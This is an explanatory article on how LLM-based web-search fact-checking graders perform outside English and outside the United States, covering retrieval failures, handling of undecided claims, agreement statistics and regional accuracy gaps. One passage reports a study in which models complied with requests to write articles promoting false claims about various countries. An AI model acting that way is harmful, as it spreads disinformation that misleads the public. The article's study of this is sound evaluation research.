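# How well automated fact-checking graders work outside English and outside the United States

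## What is a web-search grader, and where can it go wrong?

A web-search grader is a language model that takes a factual claim, searches the web for evidence and returns a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". It is one kind of LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Evaluators use these graders mainly to measure how often chatbots state falsehoods. They collect a chatbot's answers, run every claim through the grader and publish the share it rated true. Researchers running large experiments on political persuasion have scored their chatbots this way. These graders build on FActScore, a 2023 method that checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia, and SAFE, a 2024 successor that searched Google instead.

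People could do the checking, but they are expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators check some 1,950 Japanese claims, at about $7.50 and nine minutes of labour per claim. The chatbot answers in their sample contained 11.3 claims each on average, so checking 1,000 such answers would cost roughly $85,000 and take 1,700 hours. Professional fact-checkers have no spare capacity either. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) estimated that the world's 400-odd fact-checking organisations produce about 110,000 checks a year. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a model write about a million encyclopedia articles and a second model check samples of them claim by claim. They spent about $3,500 in total on commercial models, which would pay for human checks of fewer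 than 500 claims at the Japanese rate.

The evaluator gives up the assurance that the verdicts are right, and right equally often for every country. Even when the error rate is the same everywhere, errors make real differences between countries harder to see. If the grader errs more often on one country than on another, which is called differential error, the results can show a difference where none exists.

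### Language, country and political context

The complaint that graders are weaker outside English is separate from the complaint that they are weaker outside the United States, though people often treat them as one. Two claims show why they are different.

Checking a Polish politician's claim requires knowledge of Polish politics, even after the claim is translated into English. One such claim might read, "The Senate rejected the bill, but it became law anyway." This is an ordinary event in Poland, where the lower house, the Sejm, can vote down a rejection by the Senate. In the United States, a bill that the Senate has rejected does not become law, so a grader that applies American rules will mark the true claim false. Translation may even make this mistake more likely, since the original word "Senat" at least hinted at another country.

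An American claim in Spanish, such as "El vicepresidente rompió el empate en el Senado" (the vice president broke the tie in the Senate), is foreign only in its language. Many English pages cover any such vote, and the tie-breaking rule is standard American civics. The grader can go wrong by searching only in Spanish or by picking the wrong Senate, because Argentina's vice president also breaks ties.

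A claim can also concern a country without involving its politics, such as a claim about the height of Poland's tallest mountain. A claim about the Senate requires national political context, meaning the parties, institutions, laws, media and disputes that a person must know to judge it. Benchmarks mix all these kinds of claims. Of the 85 Japanese questions that Niwa and colleagues used, 47.1% concern Japan, 16.5% concern a foreign country, and the rest are global or have no location. Three are about politics, so a good score on this set is evidence about grading in Japanese but very little evidence about grading Japanese politics.

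### From text to evidence

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, so the grader first splits it into single statements (decomposition) and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone (decontextualization). For example, "it passed in May" becomes "the Polish pension bill passed in May". Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* that researchers developed these methods mainly for English. English sentences nearly always have a visible subject, but Polish sentences can omit it. "Podpisał ustawę w maju" ("[he] signed the bill in May") is a complete sentence, and the man's name may appear three sentences earlier. If the grader misses the name, nobody can look the claim up. Even in English, a search for a fragment whose subject is a pronoun misses relevant documents, according to *Decomposing and Revising What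 Language Models Generate* (2025). When the text is about an unfamiliar country, the grader may find the subject but add the wrong background, such as changing "the Senate" to "the US Senate". Every later step then checks a claim the chatbot didn't make.

Next the grader writes search queries, and it may write them in the wrong languages. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten search agents on 200 questions designed so that no single language gave access to all the clues. In 37.8% of errors the agent reached only some of the languages it needed, and in another 22.2% it switched to the wrong language. Staying in English or in the language of the prompt explained only 5.8%. These questions are puzzles, much more contrived than a typical political claim, so the percentages probably do not carry over, though the kind of failure may.

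A query in the right language can still fail if it lacks the local vocabulary. Niwa and colleagues instructed their query writer to use expressions from government releases, news and official statistics. In one of their examples, an earthquake "in 2024" becomes an earthquake in "Reiwa 6", the same year in Japan's imperial calendar, which an outsider would not think to use. Similarly, someone checking whether a Polish statute survived a constitutional challenge needs to search for the Constitutional Tribunal. Someone used to American courts might search for the Supreme Court, which in Poland is a separate body with other duties.

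Then the search engine has to return the right pages. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of language on this step. They kept 830 questions in English and translated the documents that held the answers into eleven languages, from German to Wolof, leaving a share in English for reference. With the best pairing of agent and search tool, the share of supporting documents found fell from 72.8% to 53.8%, and correct answers from 64.7% to 42.3%. Where a grader relies on a fixed reference work, the size of the local edition also matters. *Multi-FAct* (2024) linked higher grading error to the shorter articles in non-English Wikipedias, and pooling several editions brought the error close to zero.

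A web-search grader can go wrong on unfamiliar countries because of its list of trusted sources. Saeed and Razniewski score 133 domains for quality, including Britannica, the BBC and the US Congress, but no Polish newspapers. An unlisted site on an ordinary domain gets 35 points out of 100, and the grader fetches full pages only from sites that score at least 60. This is defensible for the encyclopedia subjects they were checking, but if the same grader checked claims about the Polish bill, it would not fetch full pages from most of the Polish press. Niwa and colleagues instead set the search region to Japan and compiled a list of 1,397 domains of Japanese ministries, universities, companies and media. Only two claims then had no page to check against.

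Finding the right page is most of the difficulty, but graders also lose some accuracy when reading it. Lu and colleagues repeated their test without the search, giving the agent every supporting document. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 94.7% of questions correctly from the original documents and 85.3% when each question's documents were in its assigned language. That is a drop of 9.4 points, compared with about 23 when the model had to search for itself. Contradictory sources also cause problems. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) compared answers to the same questions in English and in a local language, with documents in both languages supplied each time. The language of the question made little difference when the documents differed in what they covered, but considerably more when they contradicted each other.

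A grader can also misinterpret a source written in clear English. A reader who assumes American procedure would take a news report that the Senate rejected a bill as proof that the bill never became law, but in some countries a bill can become law despite the Senate's rejection.

Current graders query, retrieve and read in a loop. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a grader that runs a search, opens a page, searches again if the claim is still unresolved, and stops when it has enough evidence, after about nine searches and page visits per claim on average. They block the websites of professional fact-checkers so that the model has to weigh evidence instead of copying a finished verdict. An evaluator who only wants correct grades has no reason to block these sites. Without the block, though, part of the grader's accuracy comes from local fact-checkers, and a country with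 few of them will not get that benefit.

### When the search finds nothing

At the verdict step, the grader compares the claim with the evidence. It can be stricter in some languages other than English. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on one question set. The share of answers the judge marked correct matched the raters' share in English and Korean, but was 11.3 points lower in Chinese and 14.0 points lower in Hindi. These gaps are rough estimates because there were only about 50 answers per language. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), by contrast, translation into ten languages changed hardly any of a judge's verdicts, but that judge scored how AI agents had carried out tasks, not whether claims were true.

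A grader checking claims about an unfamiliar country may treat finding nothing as if it had found a contradiction. Finding nothing is evidence against a claim only if a true claim would probably have left a page the grader could find. Suppose that 98 of every 100 true claims about the US Congress leave such a page, but only 40 of every 100 true claims about Polish county councils do. A blank result is suspicious for a claim about Congress, but for a claim about a Polish county council it is likely whether or not the claim is true. If the grader counts blank results as refutations, its scores will reflect how much people write about a country.

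Early graders had this mistake built in. *FactAlign* (2024), which follows the design of FActScore and SAFE, has only two labels, "Supported" and "Not Supported", so a claim without evidence counts against the model that made it. *VERISCORE* (2024) introduced three labels: "supported", "contradicted" and "inconclusive". The "inconclusive" label matters a good deal because only 55% of claims in the paper's human study were labelled "supported".

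Saeed and Razniewski print their full grading prompt, which includes the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." The grader may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim. In one of their examples, the claim is that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that it was founded in 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that only places the school in Paris is "insufficient". The model still sometimes broke the rule, so they added a filter that changes "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the explanation contains a phrase like "does not mention". The filter changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. Wang and colleagues note that their own version of the "insufficient" label "does not imply the claim is false", and they give the same rule in the instructions for an earlier step, summarising a web page.

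Models do not always apply this rule well. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with web search on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. Its verdict matched the reference label (the human verdict a grader is compared against) on 77% of claims, but it answered "not enough information" for only about 20% of the claims with that reference label. Negative verdicts are also generally less reliable than positive ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a human audit of the *VERISCORE* grader in which annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels and 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Saeed and Razniewski likewise found the lowest human agreement on "refuted" verdicts. This is a problem because evaluators report negative verdicts as falsehoods.

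One reasonable exception to the rule is a claim that something did not happen, for instance that Japan's weather agency has not announced extreme heat for April. No page is likely to confirm that directly, so Niwa and colleagues label such a claim "supported" if none of the candidate pages mentions the event. This seems fine with about nine pages from vetted Japanese sources, but it would be dangerous with a search that found few relevant pages, because the grader would label any denial about a poorly covered country "supported", whether or not it was true.

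### From verdicts to a score

The last step is to add up the verdicts into a score. One wrong verdict changes that score more when a text contains fewer facts, and the number of facts can vary by language. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) counted, in one of its settings, an average of 51 facts per text in medium-resource languages and 26 in low-resource languages, which have less text and data available. One wrong verdict therefore moves a text's score by about two percentage points in the first group and nearly four in the second.

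For claims about different countries, the problem at this step is how to treat the ones the grader leaves undecided. Coverage, the share of claims on which the grader reaches a verdict, should be kept separate from accuracy on decided claims, the share of those verdicts that are right. In an invented example, a grader checks 1,000 claims about its home country and 1,000 about a country abroad. It decides 90% of the home claims and gets 92% of those right, which makes 828 correct verdicts, 72 wrong ones and 100 undecided claims. It decides 60% of the claims about the other country and gets 85% of those right, which makes 510 correct verdicts, 90 wrong ones and 400 undecided claims.

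| Treatment of undecided claims | What the figure measures | Home | Abroad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Grader's accuracy | 92.0% | 85.0% | 7.0 points |
| Counted as grader errors | Grader's accuracy | 82.8% | 51.0% | 31.8 points |
| Counted as false statements by the model under test | Share of claims scored false, if all are in fact true | 17.2% | 49.0% | 31.8 points |

The grader looks slightly worse abroad if undecided claims are dropped, and little better than useless there if they are counted as its errors. The last row is the most harmful because the evaluator would publish the grader's failures as a finding about the chatbot. A chatbot that made 2,000 true statements would appear to get one in six wrong about the home country and almost half wrong about the other one. The gap remains if the chatbot makes mistakes too. If 80% of its claims about each country are true,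 and the grader's mistakes and undecided verdicts fall evenly on true and false claims, the grader would mark 67.7% of the claims as true at home and 42.6% abroad.

Dropping the undecided claims is the most lenient of these options, and it overstates the grader's accuracy. The 400 claims it left undecided outside the United States are probably harder than the 600 it decided, so its accuracy would likely fall below 85% if it had to answer all 1,000.

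Saju and colleagues gave 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages to five models without web search. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Since it answered only 57%, the accuracy figure must exclude the claims it declined, which means it was right on about 42% of all claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of 63% and declined about 10%, so it was right on about 56% of all claims, more than GPT-4o. Which model is better depends on whether a declined claim or a wrong answer does more damage, so an evaluator needs to know both the accuracy and the share of claims declined.

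Whether to count undecided claims matters just as much for the score of the model under test. In the articles that Saeed and Razniewski checked against Wikipedia, the share of true claims is 97.1% if undecided claims are excluded and 68.4% if they are included. The grader refuted 1.2% of claims.

### Measuring agreement

Evaluators test a grader on a validation sample, a set of claims that qualified people have also judged, and compare the two sets of judgments. The simplest summary is the percentage of claims on which they match. Studies also report other statistics, each of which can hide some aspect of the grader's performance.

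Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect). *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between a DeepSeek judge and a human reader on 60 claims in four languages. But in one of its two comparisons, the human scored English 2.2 points above Greek on a 25-point scale, while the judge scored it 4.0 points above. With 15 claims per language, this difference could be noise, but it does show that a judge can correlate strongly with a human and still make errors that differ by language.

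AUC, the area under the curve, suits graders that return a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a grader with a high AUC in every country may still need different cut-offs between "true" and "false" in different countries.

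Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Cohen's kappa does the same for two raters. In the audit of the *VERISCORE* grader, two human annotators gave the same label on web evidence for 78% of claims, but their kappa was only 0.50, so human labels are an imperfect standard too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an average Fleiss' kappa between people and models of 0.49 for picking the better of two answers and 0.31 for scoring one answer directly, with markedly lower agreement in Bengali and Odia. A web-search grader scores claims one at a time, which is closer to the second task.

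## How much worse are verdicts on claims from other parts of the world?

In tests, models from 2023 and 2024 were correct less often on claims from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East than on claims from richer regions. The gap was about 14 percentage points in the first study to compare them. For the larger models, much of the gap came from claims they left undecided. None of these tests gave models access to the open web, so they are only indirect evidence about graders that search it.

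### Three ways of checking 600 statements

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to testing a real grader. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 on the same 600 statements, 100 from each of six world regions, under three conditions. In the first, the model judged the statement from memory alone. In the second, it worked as an agent that could look things up in Wikipedia. In the third, it received the article containing the correct answer, which shows roughly how well a grader could do if its search never failed.

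Verdicts on statements from the Global North, broadly the richer countries, were better than verdicts on those from the Global South in all three conditions. The gap remained when the model was given the right article, so failed searches cannot fully explain it.

The paper's headline figure for the gap, 29.5%, matches the average of nine relative gaps, one for each pairing of a model with a condition. It is easy to misread as 29.5 percentage points. The same gap in points makes a larger relative gap when scores are lower. If a grader is right on 85% of northern claims and 75% of southern ones, the gap is 10 points, or 12% of the northern score. If the same grader becomes much more hesitant and its scores drop to 38% and 28%, the gap is still 10 points but is now 26% of the northern score.

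The paper's other main finding is that the Wikipedia agent widened the gap between North and South. Measured in percentage points, the gap widened for Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 but not for GPT-4o.

The agent lowered GPT-4o's scores almost entirely by reducing its coverage. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o reached a verdict on only 204 of the 600 statements (34% coverage), and 197 of those verdicts were right (96.6% accuracy on decided claims). If undecided claims count as errors, its score is 32.8%, but only 7 of those 403 errors were wrong verdicts. Even if GPT-4o had made no mistakes when working from memory, the agent could have lowered its accuracy on decided claims by at most 3.4 points.

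If an evaluator drops the undecided claims, the grader is right 97% of the time, but only on the remaining third, which are claims that Wikipedia helps to settle. If those claims are more often about the Global North, a chatbot's "global" accuracy score will mostly reflect its accuracy on the Global North.

Saeed and Razniewski found a similar pattern when they checked their machine-written encyclopedia, which grew outward from a starting topic. As the articles got further from that topic, the share of claims the grader confirmed fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, the share it refuted stayed below 2%, and the share it could not verify rose from about 5% to more than 40%. They compared well-known subjects with obscure ones, not regions, but a small country's politics is an obscure subject in an English-language encyclopedia.

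A grader with open web search should do better on these statements than the 34% coverage achieved with Wikipedia. The false statements came from the fact-checking service of Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency. Wikipedia rarely covers local rumours, but AFP's articles debunking them are on the web, where a grader could simply find them unless the evaluator blocks fact-checkers' sites. The Wikipedia result is best read as a warning against giving a grader sources that are too narrow for the claims it has to check.

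### Which regions do worst?

The design of 600 statements from six regions comes from *Global-Liar*, an earlier study by an overlapping team. Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) compared two 2023 versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all without search. They asked each model about each statement five times, took the most common answer out of "true", "false" and "unclear", and counted "unclear" as wrong. The table shows their results for the 300 statements (about 50 per region) from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended.

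| Region | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | Average of all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 96% | 88% | 86% |
| Asia-Pacific | 82% | 82% | 77% |
| Europe | 86% | 78% | 75% |
| Latin America | 86% | 76% | 70% |
| Middle East | 76% | 76% | 68% |
| Africa | 64% | 48% | 58% |

Mirza and colleagues group the first three regions as the Global North and the last three as the Global South, though they note that Asia-Pacific includes countries from both groups. The average gap between the two groups is 14 points.

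Much of this gap comes from the top and bottom rows, North America and Africa. Without them, the average gap halves to 7 points, and for the two versions of GPT-4 it is only 3 and 4 points. With 50 statements per region, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the four middle regions are hard to tell apart. The paper reports highly significant regional differences, but its regression treats the five repeats of each question as separate observations. Because the repeats usually gave the same answer, the effective sample is much smaller than the regression assumes. The evidence that North American claims are easiest and African claims hardest is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general divide between North and South.

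Africa's score also fell by 16 points between the March and June versions of GPT-4, more than any other region's. Across all 300 statements, the March version left 28 undecided and got 27 wrong, while the June version left 54 undecided and got 22 wrong. The overall score fell from 82% to 75%, although accuracy on decided claims rose slightly, from 90% to 91%. This drop came from the additional undecided statements, which probably also explain most of the drop for Africa. An evaluator who switched versions while using GPT-4 to grade a chatbot could easily have concluded that the chatbot had become less truthful about Africa.

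Mirza and colleagues also tested 300 newer statements, made after the training data ended. In their regression, a statement's age mattered more than its region. The odds of a correct verdict were half as high for newer statements as for older ones, and just over a third lower for the Global South than for the Global North. Web search should help a good deal with newer statements, because recent news is online. It will help with the regional gap only where somebody has put the relevant facts online.

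### Are the claims equally hard?

A comparison between regions is fair only if the statements differ in little besides region. Both studies by this team used true statements from news outlets and false ones from AFP, which causes several problems.

The models rarely rejected a true statement. Of the 150 true statements in the older half of *Global-Liar*, no model version called more than three false, although the June version of GPT-4 left 42 undecided. Each version accepted between 21 and 39 of the 150 false statements as true. Mirza and colleagues suggest that many of the true statements were already in the models' training data, because they came from major newspapers. If so, half of the test measures how familiar a model is with each region's leading newspapers, which gives North American statements an advantage. A model might also tell true statements from false ones by style, since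 newspaper sentences don't read like Facebook rumours. That would raise its scores even without knowledge of the facts.

The subject of a claim can also hint at whether it is true. Mandava, P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, compared real and fake news articles from India. The phrase "United States" appeared in 5.1% of the real articles and 1.2% of the fake ones, and "Europe" in 2.6% and 0.5%. Their explanation is that people pay for fake news to sway opinion, and would gain little by swaying Indian readers about a foreign election.

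They then trained a small neural network on the Indian articles and tested it on a standard collection of Western ones, where it labelled 847 of 937 fake articles as real. It had apparently learned to treat names like "Washington" as a sign of truth. A large language model works very differently and may not make this mistake, but if it has even a weak form of the same bias, it will too often rate claims about America as true and claims about India as false. Using equal numbers of true and false statements per region does not fix this, because the true ones can still be about different subjects from the false ones.

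Even the region labels are not fully reliable. Coelho and colleagues list a claim about Biafra, a part of Nigeria that tried to secede in the 1960s, under Europe. One mislabelled claim does not change the results, but if labels are based on where claims were published instead of what they are about, the regional difference the study is meant to measure will be harder to measure accurately.

*WorldBench* avoids the problem of subject matter by asking the same question about every country, using World Bank statistics. It still finds significant differences by region and income level in how well models such as GPT-4 and Gemini remember the figures. Differences in topic therefore cannot explain the whole gap, at least in recall. But a grader with web search could look up most of these figures, because the World Bank publishes them in English and in the same format for nearly every country, whereas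 it could not as easily look up what a minister said in a provincial town.

### When fact-checkers supply both the true and the false claims

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the mismatch between newspapers and AFP by taking both true and false claims from professional fact-checkers. The researchers sampled 5,000 claims in 47 languages from 174 organisations, and two annotators sorted them by content into Global North and Global South. If a claim only implied a place, as in "we are one of the four countries that consume more sugar", the annotators used the fact-checker's home country. They set aside claims not tied to any place, such as the boiling point of water. The comparison tested nine models without web search on 1,000 claims from each group, balanced between true and false.

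For the larger models, the share of claims given a verdict fell more than accuracy did. GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2 70B reached a verdict 22.0% to 28.4% less often on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North. These appear to be relative decreases, so a model that decided 40% of northern claims would decide around 30% of southern ones. Accuracy on decided claims fell by 3.9% for GPT-4o, which was not statistically significant, and by 6.2% to 12.1% for Mixtral, o1-preview and all three Llama models. The two smaller Llama models reached a verdict only about 12% less often, mainly because they kept giving verdicts whether or not they had the relevant knowledge.

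Qazi and colleagues also report "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts an undecided claim as a success because the model avoided a mistake. GPT-4o scored higher on this measure for claims from the Global South than for claims from the Global North. The measure is close to useless for a grader, because a grader that never reached a verdict would score 100%, though it is a sensible way to score a chatbot that answers medical questions.

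Coverage also depends on the wording of the prompt and on what counts as a verdict. In this study GPT-4o gave a verdict on fewer than 40% of claims under some prompts, compared with 57% in the study by Saju and colleagues. The two studies used different claims, but their prompts and scoring rules also differed. Qazi and colleagues mostly asked ordinary questions such as "Is this true?" and counted any reply containing "probably" or "partly" as undecided, while Saju and colleagues asked for only a label. Evaluators comparing coverage between countries therefore have to use the same prompt and scoring rules for each.

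The most encouraging result is for o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. It decided 72% of all claims and got 84% of those right. On claims about the Global South, its coverage fell by 12.4%, about half as much as for the other large models, and its accuracy on decided claims fell by 6.2%. The smaller fall in coverage suggests that better models can narrow that gap, although one model is weak evidence.

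The claims in *Scaling Truth* are in their original languages, so its lower score for the Global South could be due to language instead of country. Language cannot easily explain the gap in *Global-Liar*, which is entirely in English, with nearly half of its false Latin American statements translated from Spanish or Portuguese. The gap in *Scaling Truth*, however, is hard to attribute to mismatched sources. Since both studies find a gap, at least part of it is probably real.

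### What 61,514 claims add

The largest collection, by Saju and colleagues, sorts claims by language instead of region and takes them from fact-checks published between 2007 and 2024. GPT-3.5 declined 17% of the claims, Llama 3.1 70B declined 26% and Mixtral 8x7B declined 37%. GPT-4o declined the most and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models, was right on the largest share of all claims, about 58%. Mixtral was right on about 34%.

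The detailed breakdown by language and topic covers only GPT-3.5. Its error rate was 49.9% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, compared with 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. It was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and the environment and 21.9% of claims about health. It was also wrong more often on claims stated as facts (41.2%) than on claims phrased as opinions (21.3%). The gap was wider when these effects combined. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 67.6% of Serbian claims about the economy or environment that were stated as facts and made before 2019, compared with 5.2% of German health claims that were phrased as opinions and made after 2019.

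GPT-3.5 may know little about Serbia, but the ranking by language doesn't show how much it knows about each country. The Arabic claims could come from any of about twenty countries, and the English ones include claims from India and Nigeria as well as the United States. The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the ranking. Italian has plenty of text, yet in a regression that controlled for a claim's age, type and label, the odds of a correct verdict in Italian were half those in English.

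Local fact-checkers' habits may explain some of these differences. Fact-checkers mostly publish on false claims. In the pool from which Qazi and colleagues drew their sample, 125,215 of 137,393 claims were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have been right 91% of the time. If one country's fact-checkers debunk hoaxes and another's check politicians' statistics, many of them true, a model that tends to answer "false" will score higher on the first country's claims even if it has no better information about that country. Saju and colleagues didn't give each language the same mix of true and false claims. They also counted "partly false" and "misleading" as false, and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on these borderline cases, so a language whose fact-checkers often use such verdicts will seem harder.

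Some of the "claims" don't assert anything. One Italian example is a headline that translates as "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration", yet its reference label is "mostly true". All five models correctly declined to give a verdict, but this lowers their coverage in Italian.

Results on newer claims also suggest that these scores measure more than knowledge. GPT-3.5 was right on 66% of the claims from before its training data ended and 80% of those from afterwards, and GPT-4o improved from 73% to 80%, although neither model could have learned about the later events in training. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models were partly judging how plausible a claim sounds. Mirza and colleagues found the opposite on their balanced set, where scores fell sharply on newer statements. Part of the difference arises because they counted "unclear" as wrong, and the models gave that answer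 more often on newer statements. But if most recently fact-checked claims are false, guessing "false" would also produce the improvement that Saju and colleagues found. Such guessing could also produce a regional gap on unbalanced data.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Nobody appears to have published a region-by-region test of current models with open web search, so we don't know whether the gap has narrowed. The regional studies above used models that are now at least two years old, and only Coelho and colleagues let their models look anything up.

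The closest test from 2026 is *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write articles promoting false claims about different countries rather than grade claims. Giving the models retrieved evidence reduced how often they complied by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between languages and regions. Khan and colleagues attribute this variation to unequal access to good sources, which would fit with search helping most where there is more good material online. However, the study tested older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

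*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) covers far more countries but provides less information about accuracy. Hung asked Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, for eight statistics about AI in each of 213 countries and territories. Hung counted an answer as "factual" if it contained a figure, right or wrong, and 11.4% of answers did. Angola is among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most "factual" answers, which is possible because many of the model's answers were neither.

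Other recent work covers more languages instead. Niwa and colleagues cover Japanese, and *AfrIFact* (2026) covers ten African languages, noting that researchers rarely evaluate current systems in places such as Africa. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) finds that models judge claims best in English even when the same claims are presented in eight languages. None of these studies compares countries while keeping the language the same.

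Current graders probably decide many more claims than GPT-4o did with Wikipedia. The o1-preview result is evidence of this, and the web contains far more information than an encyclopedia. It is harder to guess how the gap between regions has changed. If search adds as many verdicts for Africa as for North America, the gap in points stays the same. If it adds more for North America, the gap grows even though the grader has improved everywhere.

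Rerunning the 600 statements with a current model and open search would cost little, but the result would be hard to interpret. AFP's verdicts on the false statements and the newspaper articles behind the true ones are online, so the grader could score well by looking up the answers. A convincing test needs new claims on the same subjects from each region, with unpublished verdicts from people who know the country.

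## What does web search find about smaller countries?

A grader checking a claim about American politics can often find an article in which a professional fact-checker has already judged that claim. Most smaller countries have far fewer such articles. In a test on nine Latin American countries, more than half of the news that search engines returned came from abroad. Nobody appears to have measured how many wrong verdicts result, so the evidence on error rates is mostly indirect.

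### How much of the grader's skill is looking up the answer?

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on just over 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to pick one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer that they did not have enough information.

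The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that rating) with recall (the share of claims with that rating that it identifies correctly). Macro F1 is the unweighted average across the six ratings. A model that confuses "mostly false" with "false" scores badly even if it can tell true claims from false ones.

Without search, no model scored above 0.38. DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the results varied widely by provider. Search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.23 to 0.57, while the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.32 to 0.27. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its roughly 6,100 answers, so it may have rarely used its search tool.

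The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, picked from a database of about 24,000. With six summaries per claim, the score of o3-mini, a reasoning model without web search, rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* quotes the researchers' conclusion that models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The test doesn't really support the claim about reasoning, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model only had to find the matching summary and copy the rating.

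Web search gives a grader much the same shortcut. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim in 46% of its answers. Only 64% of its answers contained any link, so about seven in ten of the answers that cited something cited the finished verdict. A link doesn't prove that the model copied the rating, and an answer without links may have relied on PolitiFact too. (Missing links are also a problem in non-English answers, according to a study by European broadcasters.)

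In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) searched the web for 17,856 PolitiFact claims, excluding well-known American fact-checking sites and any result that mentioned words like "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk". Only 667 claims (3.7%) returned no results, so nearly all of these American political claims had something online besides the fact-check.

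The evidence found by web search did not help the models much. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct rating out of five for 35.7% of claims without evidence and 40.5% with it. On a simpler true-or-false version, evidence raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 73.4%. GPT-4o's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 27% to 77% when it could search freely.

Published fact-checks probably explain a good part of this difference, but not all of it. Sahitaj and colleagues entered each claim as the search query without rewording it, took the top ten results and gave the models short snippets. A current grader rewrites its queries and reads whole pages, so it would get more information from the same restricted web.

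A grader that uses published fact-checks as a shortcut could be more accurate for some countries than for others, even if it weighs evidence equally well for all of them. Suppose a grader is right on 95% of claims when it finds a published fact-check and on 70% when it doesn't. If it finds one for half of its American claims and for 5% of its Paraguayan claims, it will be right on 82.5% of the American claims and about 71% of the Paraguayan ones.

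The gap may be smaller in use than in tests. Every claim in a PolitiFact test set has a PolitiFact article, but fact-checkers have never covered most of the statements a chatbot makes. A grader is therefore likely to score higher on PolitiFact claims than it would on American claims in general. Its score in political persuasion experiments would probably fall between the two, since a chatbot arguing about taxes or immigration will repeat some of the common claims that fact-checkers tend to choose.

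A grader will fail to find the answer more often for a smaller country, so what it does in those cases matters more. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, the matching summary was missing from those supplied to the models for 2% to 4% of claims. The models should arguably have answered "not enough information", but they often gave a rating anyway. This affects few verdicts on American claims, but it would affect most verdicts in a country with hardly any fact-checks.

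### Where are the fact-checkers?

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre in the United States. Roughly 80 countries have none. The United States had 61 projects at the end of 2025, about one in seven worldwide. India, with four times as many people, has about two dozen.

Ryan's *2025 census* (2025) counts 139 fact-checking projects in Europe at the end of 2024, 66 or 67 in Africa and 38 or 39 in South America. These counts are less certain where fact-checking is sparse. Stencel and Ryan (2024), in *With half the planet going to the polls in 2024, fact-checking sputters*, had put Africa's total at around 55 for 2021 to 2023. The Lab regularly revises old figures when it finds projects it missed, and Africa's total rose by about a fifth within a year.

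The supply is even more uneven by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, looked at 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession. Together they cover 48 languages, but 59 organisations work mainly in English, and 24 languages have only one organisation each.

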